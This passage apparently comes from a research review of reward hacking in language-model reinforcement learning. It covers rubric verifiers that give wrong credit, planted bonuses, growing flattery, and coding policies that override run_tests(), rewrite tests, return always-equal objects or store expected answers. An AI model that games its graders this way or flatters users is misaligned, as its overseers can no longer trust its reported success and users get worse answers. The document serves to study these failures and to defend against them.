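For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Before training, they compared both verifiers with a reference panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in each subject. In science, most of the weak verifier's errors were giving credit when it should have refused it.

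The panel played no part in the training itself. Every 25 steps, it graded the policy's responses to 300 test questions. A criterion is newly credited if the verifier accepts it at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one. Let $N_k$ be 1 for such a criterion, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that are wrong:

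$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

with both sums running over all the test questions. This is a cautious measure, since a credit counts as wrong only if the panel is unanimous.

Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak verifier also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

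On HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak medical verifier scored best at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier kept almost all of its gain.

### Many small errors, or one habit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them. In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the response had only implied or had left out. The other 29.4% were loose matches, such as accepting a related concept in place of the required one. These proportions barely changed during training and were similar for both subjects and both verifiers.

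This resembles selection on a trait with many small causes. Each wrong credit adds little, but the total grows over hundreds of steps, and no type of error displaces the others. If a single exploit had spread suddenly, its type of error would probably have become a larger share of the total.

But the stable mix is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three types describe the verifier's mistakes, not the policy's habits. A single habit, such as mentioning every loosely relevant topic, could produce all three. The weak verifier also gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions across the three types. The mix may therefore depend more on how language models grade than on what the policy learned. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise attribute it to limits of rubric verification.

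The rising exploitation rate doesn't prove that hacking sped up. Suppose a policy gains ten wrong credits between consecutive checkpoints, while its honest new credits fall from 16 to 5 as the easy improvements run out. The rate rises from 38% to 67%, although the policy gains wrong credits at a constant speed. Also, because the policy's outputs are sampled, a criterion that the verifier credits half the time will count as newly credited at about a quarter of the checkpoints, even after the policy has stopped changing.

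To show drift, researchers would need to collect many responses to the same question at each checkpoint and count the wrongly credited criteria in each response. They could then check whether the counts form a single hump that moves during training or two separate humps. The published averages combine 300 questions, so small, separate sweeps on each question could produce the same curve as drift. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

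A similar experiment gives some reason to suspect a habit shared across questions. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and scored it every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. Both scores changed gradually, but late in training the responses had become repetitive and template-like. Many rubrics contained the same generic criteria, such as "well-organized", so one template could earn credit on many questions.

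As a remedy, Yang and colleagues dropped a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every response in a group. In science, dropping half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

Some rubrics give partial credit within a criterion as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on criteria that a program cannot check. But a response earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. A policy's reward could therefore rise gradually on the optional criteria but still change abruptly on the essential ones.

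### A planted bonus on a graded score

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment with a known exploit. Like Prime Intellect's planted keyword, the exploit earns a hidden bonus:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,b$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is a judge's graded score for the response, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments the bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5, equal to about 13 average criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics. The CHERRL team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. Each of the eight runs paired one dataset with one of four rewarded features, which were a particular set of words, a blessing or other warm phrase, explicit self-praise,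 and a fixed three-part format.

The rewarded feature should spread by a sweep even though the clean score is graded, because the clean score adds no intermediate steps between having the feature and lacking it. Two responses that differ only in that feature are always 0.5 apart, and a half-hearted compliment earns either the whole bonus or none. The clean score can still change the speed of the sweep, either by adding to the standard deviation or because the feature tends to occur in better or worse responses.

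The CHERRL team defined onset with two measures. One was the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the other was the share of responses with the feature among those whose biased score was at least 0.99. Onset was the first step at which both passed set levels. They repeated this for 12 pairs of levels and took the most common answer. Six of the eight runs had an onset:

| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset step | Range over the 12 pairs |
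|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

The team nonetheless describes the emergence of these exploits as "gradual rather than abrupt", and reports the ranges for that reason. This is compatible with a sweep, because an S-shaped curve has no single starting point and a stricter level always gives a later onset. In four of the six runs, the range is at most 14 steps wide. The levels were also fairly high. At a gap of 0.08 to 0.12, 16% to 24% of all responses earned the bonus, so the exploit was already taking over by these onsets.

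### Good answers and early onsets

The odds ratio is the odds that a good response has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor one does. The CHERRL team found that features with low odds ratios had later onsets. They suggest that training on the clean score makes a feature more common if it already occurs in good responses, which helps the policy find the bonus. This would be a correlated response, like the foxes' floppy ears.

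The pattern across the six runs is strong (rank correlation −0.83), but the odds ratio alone is unlikely to explain such large delays. Suppose half of ordinary responses are good. With an odds ratio of 0.53, about 35% of self-praising responses would be good. Even if a good response scored a full point more than a poor one, the net advantage of self-praise would fall only from 0.5 to 0.35. Its odds would then take about 1.4 times as long to grow by the same amount, but the latest onset came seven times as late as the earliest.

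Further runs with different bonus sizes also fail to support the explanation. The team varied $\alpha$ for the particular words on HealthBench and the three-part format on VerInstruct, and concluded that the link with the odds ratio held at every bonus size. Their own figures don't bear this out:

| Bonus | Onset: words, format | Odds ratio over 60 steps: words, format | Odds ratio over 30 steps: words, format |
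|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133, 316 | 0.79, 0.88 | 0.77, 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 91, 301 | 0.91, 0.86 | 0.78, 1.01 |
| 1.0 | 70, 262 | 0.87, 0.95 | 0.81, 1.07 |

The words always took over first, but they had the higher odds ratio in only one of the six comparisons.

Starting frequency probably explains much of the difference between runs. Two runs showed no hacking, one with a bonus for warm phrases on VerInstruct and one with a bonus for the three-part format on HealthBench. The team attributes both results to the rarity of these features and expects that much longer training might produce the hacks. The same bonus for warm phrases led to the earliest onset of all on HealthBench, where a reassuring closing suits a medical answer.

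### How fast the features spread

In five of the six hacked runs, the share of responses with the rewarded feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of onset. On HealthBench, the share of high-scoring responses containing the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

Growth also seems to have accelerated in that run. Between 20% and 60%, the odds of the feature grew by about 10% per step. If they had grown that fast from the beginning, the words would have appeared in only about one response in 40,000 at first. With 1,000 rollouts per step, they would have appeared about five times in the first 30 steps, too few for a meaningful odds ratio. The odds therefore probably grew more slowly at first, as they do for a rare exploit under ordinary policy gradients.

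The three-part format spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses. By this report's calculation, its odds grew about 1/25 as fast as those of the words on HealthBench. The CHERRL team thinks the format was harder to produce. When they asked the untrained model for each feature directly, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

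Bonus size had surprisingly little effect on the speed of spread. The words took 29 steps to go from 20% to 60% with a bonus of 0.3, 18 with 0.5 and 20 with 1.0. This could be mostly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which a larger bonus also increases. If clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 should make the feature spread only about 1.6 times as fast in the middle of the sweep.

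Bonus size made almost no difference to how quickly the format spread. The format's share reached 20% at step 171, 171 or 169, and 30% at step 311, 311 or 312. The team takes this as support for their view that difficulty limits the spread. But the bonus may not have been the main cause, because training on the clean score may already have been making three-part answers more common. Counting such answers in a run with no bonus would help to decide between these explanations. The onset did move from step 316 to step 262 as the bonus grew, but this may be due to how onset is defined. If the required gap stayed the same, a larger bonus would reach it with fewer hacked responses.

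### Why the comparison is not a clean test

The two experiments fit the expected pattern, with many small credits producing a slow rise and one large bonus usually producing a fast one. They also differ in other ways that could explain the contrast:

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | CHERRL |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | arose by itself | planted |
| Value of one exploit | about 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Where it works | often specific to one question | on every prompt |
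| What the researchers counted | wrong share of new credits | share of responses with the feature |
| Time between measurements | 25 steps | one step |
| Policy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |

The size of the exploit is the most serious of these differences, because an all-or-nothing exploit worth 0.04 would also spread slowly when honest scores vary a lot. Measuring every 25 steps could also hide an abrupt change, since the words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in fewer than 25 steps.

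A cleaner test could compare two sets of CHERRL runs that use the same model and prompts. One set would give a bonus of 0.5 for any self-praise, and the other would give 0.1 per sentence of self-praise, up to 0.5. If partial credit makes the exploit drift rather than spread suddenly, the average amount of self-praise should start rising earlier and more steadily in the second set, provided that the policy's first responses already vary in how much they contain. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.

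### Length from checkpoint to checkpoint

Length is the easiest continuous trait to follow, and Mahmoud and colleagues recorded it during training with the strong medical verifier. These are the average lengths of the policy's answers to HealthBench questions:

| Training step | Average length in characters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,067 |
| 25 | 2,247 |
| 75 | 2,692 |
| 125 | 2,859 |
| 225 | 3,126 |
| 325 | 3,339 |
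| 425 | 3,470 |

Answers grew by about eight characters per step over the first 75 steps and by about two per step after that. The trait model predicts this slowdown when a policy starts with plenty of variation and then loses some of it, or when a KL penalty pulls it back. A rare discrete template would have spread slowly at first. But a template that was already common could have produced a similar curve, and the averages can't rule that out.

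The extra length made the answers worse in ways the rubrics largely did not capture. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. On the original medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time. Without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers 78.4% of the time. They rated the trained model's answers higher for completeness but lower for accuracy, relevance and especially conciseness.

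A graded score does not always make answers much longer. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model against a reward model for 1,000 steps without any length penalty. Its average response grew only 11%, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model's responses grew by 10%. Length can change gradually and surely varied between responses, so the growth was probably small because length covaried only weakly with the reward.

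Length does not always rise steadily. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that, without a length penalty, answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them hardly changed in length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), when training had no penalty, responses grew more and more erratically until their length exploded.

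A continuous trait, such as output length, can also collapse suddenly. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to pick the better of two research ideas. As training neared 24,000 steps, its outputs grew much longer and its reward dropped sharply. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for an answer in the required format, and the reward recovered. The grader checked only the final answer and the format, so it gave no partial credit for slightly shorter reasoning.

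### Flattery from checkpoint to checkpoint

Flattery is harder to measure, and some studies test for it only before and after a whole stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that the last reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 3, an open model, raised one measure of sycophancy by 11.7 percentage points. This comparison can't show whether the increase was gradual.

The best published example of a drift in flattery comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter model with judges that followed different rubrics. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, one rubric emphasized the value and another its opposite. They deliberately chose values likely to make a judge favour flattery. For instance, the rubric emphasizing social harmony rewarded avoiding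 awkward corrections even when the user was wrong.

A separate grader then scored each model's replies to a fixed set of messages. It rated agreement from 0, for a strong challenge, to 6, for explicit validation. It also flagged agreement as inappropriate if the user's claim called for correction. The table gives the average difference between models trained with the two kinds of rubric:

| Training step | Difference in agreement score | Difference in inappropriate agreement, percentage points |
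|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 0.05 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 2.95 |

From step 250 to step 1,000, the difference in agreement score grew by about 0.016 every 100 steps, with no sign of a takeover. Averaging over 20 pairs of runs could hide jumps at different times, but by step 250 the difference was already positive in all 20 pairs, which a few early jumps could not have produced. The effect was small, even though Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked the values to make it likely. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

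A steady average does not show how individual replies changed. Every reply might have become slightly more agreeable. Or about 3% of replies might have switched from a strong challenge to explicit validation. That would raise the average by 0.17 and inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, almost exactly the differences at step 1,000. To tell these apart, researchers would need the share of replies at each of the seven levels, preferably from repeated replies to the same message.

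## Evidence from code scored by tests

Programs are easier to judge than flattery because they can be run on tests not used in training. Several experiments from 2026 used such tests to track hacking as it developed. In nearly all of them, a cheat that passed all the training tests at once took over partway through training, with or without partial credit. The trait picture predicts this for all-or-nothing cheats. None of the experiments was designed to combine partial credit with an exploit that a program could use a little at a time.

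### What the graders rewarded

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used the reward

$$R = 0.5\,[\text{compiles}] + 3\,[\text{accepted}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The grader accepts a program that passes every test or cheats successfully. Deng and colleagues used the same numbers, and so did Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In one set of runs, Wong and colleagues replaced the second term with 3 times the share of tests passed. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave 1 if the test file accepted the answer and 0 if it did not, plus a reward for correct formatting.

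Partial credit was standard only in an experiment on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. The reward in that experiment, from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), was the share of an incomplete set of tests that a program passed.

| Experiment | Partial credit | Exploit | Exploit has degrees | How hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
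| Wong and colleagues, standard reward | no | replace the function that runs the tests | no | takeover |
| Wong and colleagues, fractional reward | yes | the same | no | takeover, slightly later |
| Beigi and colleagues | yes | three cheats that each pass everything | no | long quiet period, then a rise to 65% |
| Deng and colleagues, first set of tasks | no | replace the function that runs the tests | no | takeover at widely varying times |
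| Deng and colleagues, second set of tasks | no | store the answers to visible examples | yes | a rare form of cheating came to dominate |
| Wu and Tang | no | rewrite the tests | no | failed attempts, retreat, takeover |
| Khalifa and colleagues | no | rewrite the checker or change the problem | no | takeover as honest progress stalled or reversed |

### Changing only the scoring

Wong and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode problems, with ten runs for each reward. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the program. A program that defined its own run_tests() replaced the real tests.

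With partial credit, hacking took over slightly later than under all-or-nothing scoring, but the difference was not statistically significant, and hacking ended at about the same level. The first hack came no later, so the extra time fell between the first hack and the takeover. The first 50 hacks received smaller advantages than they did under all-or-nothing scoring.

The smaller advantages follow from how GRPO calculates them. Suppose one of the sixteen rollouts in a group cheats and the other fifteen fail. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the failures all score the same and the cheat's advantage is 3.87. If the failures instead pass 40% of the tests on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the advantage drops to about 2.0. Wong and colleagues attribute the drop to the higher average reward. By this report's calculation, the spread of the failures' scores matters more,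 because if every failure passed exactly 40% of the tests, the cheat's advantage would again be 3.87. Prime Intellect's planted keyword also spread later when the grader averaged its checks.

Ten runs per reward may be too few to detect a modest delay. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times in almost the same coding environment. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the average error was 24%.

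This experiment is the closest available test of partial credit, but it changed only the grader. The cheat still received either full marks or nothing, so it was expected to take over under both rewards.

Partial credit also led to a different failure in two runs, one of them without the loophole, in which answers suddenly grew longer until they hit the length limit. Wong and colleagues think long, useless programs became more common because, in some groups, they got a higher advantage than partly correct ones.

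### Partial credit with cheats that pass everything

Beigi and colleagues give the fullest record of hacking under partial credit. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model on about 3,200 problems. Their grader had three known weaknesses: a program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit early, or add a configuration file that interferes with the testing tool. They measured true quality with a complete set of tests that they never used in training.

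The pass rate on the proxy tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the true tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Beigi and colleagues dated the onset of sustained hacking to about step 164, when the hack rate reached 25% and stayed there at the next evaluation. The true pass rate had therefore started to fall about sixty steps before the onset they identified. The hack rate later levelled off near 65%, after rising mostly in the last sixty steps.

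This looks like the earlier ten-test example, in which small cheats spread slowly until a large one took over, except that here the model saw only the problem statement. It could not easily special-case hidden tests one by one, so partial credit probably went mostly to programs that handled some inputs correctly. The policy did not get stuck on these partial scores, although Shang and colleagues' simplified policies could.

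At least one of the cheats appeared long before the takeover. In a published example, the model returned the always-equal object at step 40, and its reasoning treated this as a legitimate solution. By step 140, its reasoning described the program as one that would pass the tests without solving the problem. A rare discrete variant typically appears long before it takes over.

Blocking two of the model's three cheats changed which cheat it used more than it changed how often it cheated. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues made three copies of the model and continued training each with a different pair of cheats blocked. Sixty steps later, the remaining cheat appeared in 49% to 61% of programs, depending on the cheat.

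### Programs between honest and hacked

Before hacking took over, an intermediate class of programs became more common. Beigi and colleagues call these programs narrow-honest and define the classes by two scores:

| Class | Proxy tests passed | True tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-honest | at least 80% | at least 80% |
| Narrow-honest | at least 80% | more than 10% but less than 80% |
| Hack | at least 80% | less than 10% |
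| Ordinary failure | less than 80% | any share |

Either a gradual drift or two separate replacements could explain the order in which the classes rose. In a drift, accepted programs would gradually pass fewer of the true tests, so most would move from robust to narrow and then to hacked. With two replacements, programs that overlook difficult inputs would spread first, and all-or-nothing cheats would displace them later. If the scores formed a single peak that drifted, narrow programs would at some point be the large majority of accepted programs. With separate replacements, they would not necessarily be. The distribution of true scores on individual problems would distinguish the two explanations.

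The later rise in hacking probably came from replacement. In the copies with two cheats blocked, the remaining cheat accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks, which means few hacks were just narrow programs whose true score had fallen below 10%.

The label "honest" may not fit some narrow programs. This class can include a program that overlooks an unusual input without cheating, but it can also include one that solves a third of the cases and stores answers for others. Beigi and colleagues also removed directions in the model's internal activity that they had linked to understanding the grader. This lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, but it also made narrow programs rarer and ordinary failures more common. At least some narrow programs may therefore have depended on the model's understanding of the grader.

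The cut-offs could also hide a graded exploit early in training. A program that special-cases a few tests and passes 70% of all the tests counts as an ordinary failure, however much of its score comes from cheating.

### Understanding the grader before exploiting it

Beigi and colleagues also measured how well the model could identify and explain the gap between the proxy tests and the real task. At each checkpoint, they showed it the same set of hacked programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass them without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The combined measure was the share of programs for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

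This share passed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The lead depends on the levels chosen, although Beigi and colleagues report the same order at nearby levels. Their forecasts are stronger evidence. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, those with low understanding averaged a hack rate of 5% twenty steps later, compared with 37% for those with high understanding.

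The early signal shows that a change can already be under way while the hack rate is still low. It does not show that the exploit itself came in degrees, because the model's understanding could improve gradually even though each program either contained a cheat or did not.

The forecasts also suggest that the hack rate rose more abruptly in individual runs than on the average curve. The average rate rose from 25% to about 40% between steps 164 and 180, which doubled the odds of hacking, whereas a rise from below 5% to 37% in twenty steps multiplies the odds by at least eleven. Averaging runs whose hack rates rose at different times would flatten the curve.

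Checkpoints with a hack rate of 15% to 30% but low understanding averaged a hack rate of only 25% twenty steps later. This does not fit a simple sweep, in which the rate should be rising quickly at that stage. Many of these checkpoints' hacks may have been badly overfitted programs that used none of the three cheats.

Beigi and colleagues also switched one copy of the model to the true reward. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while its measured understanding hardly changed. When they restored the flawed grader after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. They describe this as 7.5 times as fast, but the original run started with much rarer hacks. Hacking rose at least as quickly from checkpoints in the first phase with similarly low hack rates and high understanding. The hacks and understanding that remained are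 therefore enough to explain the fast return.

### Hacks spread where correct programs are scarce

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a successful hack gets the same reward as a correct program, and plain gradients tend to favour whichever of the two is already more common. How often the model writes correct programs should therefore affect whether hacking takes over.

Wu and Tang let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite the function that ran the tests but did not prompt them to. Attempts to hack were common early, fell, and then rose again, rather than following an S-shaped curve. During the first ten steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests but kept checks that their own programs failed. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems until about step 25, when they returned to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. The same three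 phases appeared with all five random seeds for each model. By the end, Phi hacked 99.9% of the test problems and Llama 78.9%.

In evolutionary terms, a common but useless variant declined while a rarer, rewarded one spread. A starting hack rate that counted every attempt would have predicted this poorly. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what kind of output would pass from their attempts at honest solutions. Selection among the remaining rewrites could have had the same effect.

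Partial credit might have shortened or prevented the retreat, though nobody appears to have tested this. If the grader had given credit for each self-written check a program passed, some of the early rewrites would have earned part of the reward.

Wu and Tang tested the role of correct programs by limiting how many could contribute to each update, which used 256 rollouts. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the retreat from hacking and made hacking take over sooner. On easier problems with no limit, Phi never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did.

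Wong and colleagues found a similar effect. All ten runs on their standard problems ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on an easier set, where hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easier runs made almost no difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented hacking from taking over some runs rather than only delaying it.

Deng and colleagues also found that starting with the easiest problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. They suggest this is because the hard problems are left until late in training, when few correct programs remain to compete with any hack the model has found.

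In *Countdown-Code*, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and can edit both its solution and the test file. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and two of them began to hack as their true reward levelled off. Several other models hacked only after fine-tuning on demonstrations, 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. In two of these models, true reward fell as hacking began.

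A plateau in true reward suggests hacks mostly replaced failures, while a fall means they also replaced correct answers. One model whose true reward levelled off tried several ways to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, then changed the target to 175, which it could reach. A fall is weak evidence about causes, though, because a hacked answer cannot count as correct, so hacks would lower the true reward simply by taking over.

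Khalifa and colleagues smoothed their charts of the hack rate with a rolling average, which makes any jump look more gradual. Their evidence on starting frequency is more informative. They fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking began earlier with 10% or 20% than with 5%. Starting frequency therefore affects when hacking begins if little else changes, although it did not reliably predict this across Deng and colleagues' more varied runs.

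### From one problem to another

Deng and colleagues built their simulator, SimHack, to predict when hacking would reach half of rollouts. For each problem, it tracks the logarithm of the ratio of hacking rollouts to those that are neither hacks nor correct. Let $\Delta$ be the change in this logarithm since training began. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta\,b_t$$

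where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The multiplicative term $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the change that has already occurred, and the additive term $b_t$ introduces new change. Both depend on the latest batch of rollouts, and hacks on one problem can affect $b_t$ for every other problem.

The equation can produce several kinds of takeover. If $A_t$ is zero and $b_t$ is constant, the logarithm rises in a straight line, as it does under the replicator dynamic. If $A_t$ is positive, the rise speeds up, which lengthens the quiet period relative to the takeover.

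Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict onset for eight training recipes with a four-billion-parameter model. The average error in the median onset was 11.3%, less than half the error from using five real runs of the same recipe. One recipe with a lower learning rate had no error under either method, apparently because its runs never reached one half and were all counted as ending at the last step. Without that recipe, the average error is 13% for SimHack and 27% for the five real runs. These forecasts are good evidence that the timing is partly predictable, but not that each term in the equation describes the real mechanism.

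Sampling more rollouts per problem also made hacking start earlier. Suppose a hack appears in one rollout in 1,000 and nothing else affects the score. Increasing the group from 16 to 64 rollouts raises the chance that it contains the hack from 1.6% to 6.2%. A lone hack is a smaller share of the larger group but gets a larger advantage. By this report's own calculation, the average push toward the hack roughly doubles.

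In the second set of tasks, the prompt showed example tests, and a program could earn full marks by passing only those. Incorrect algorithms that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first. Programs that stored the expected answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. The plain gradient predicts the opposite for two equally rewarded behaviours with separate logits.

Hacks spreading from one problem to another could explain the reversal. Storing answers works on nearly all problems, so each success can reinforce the same behaviour on others, whereas a particular wrong algorithm works on only a few. When Deng and colleagues ranked problems by how strongly hacks on them affected other problems, a grid-colouring problem came first. Their example program for it stored answers for three grid sizes and returned 0 for every other size.

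### Partial credit for partial cheating

Code can store some of the answers or all of them, but Deng and colleagues' grader gave no credit for an incomplete set. A direct test of drift would need a grader that gives credit for each stored answer.

Fractional graders produce a range of scores in practice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, examined groups of sixteen programs that did not all score the same. Of these groups, 77.5% had at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the programs passed some but not all of the tests. Partial credit sped up early learning under GRPO but did not raise the final success rate. The early gain was smaller with RLOO, a similar algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation.

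Li and colleagues measured correctness, not hacking, though they warn that partial credit can reinforce shortcuts such as overfitting to the tests. Their scores show differences that selection can act on, but not how much of that variation came from cheating.

One of Wong and colleagues' experiments outside coding comes closer to the missing combination. A model wrote short biographies, and part of its reward rose with the number of factual claims, up to 15. Each invented fact could slightly raise the reward for detail while reducing accuracy. Wong and colleagues describe the hacking as progressive, but they say the same of a medical task that gave a fixed half mark for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The model already agreed with such suggestions before training, so the gradual change in that task may reflect a behaviour that was common from the start more than a graded exploit.

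The simplest coding experiment would apply Wong and colleagues' fractional reward to Deng and colleagues' tasks with visible examples. Researchers could give credit for each example passed, prevent programs from interfering with the tests, and compare the results with those from all-or-nothing scoring. If partial credit produces drift, the average number of stored answers should start rising before complete hacks become common.
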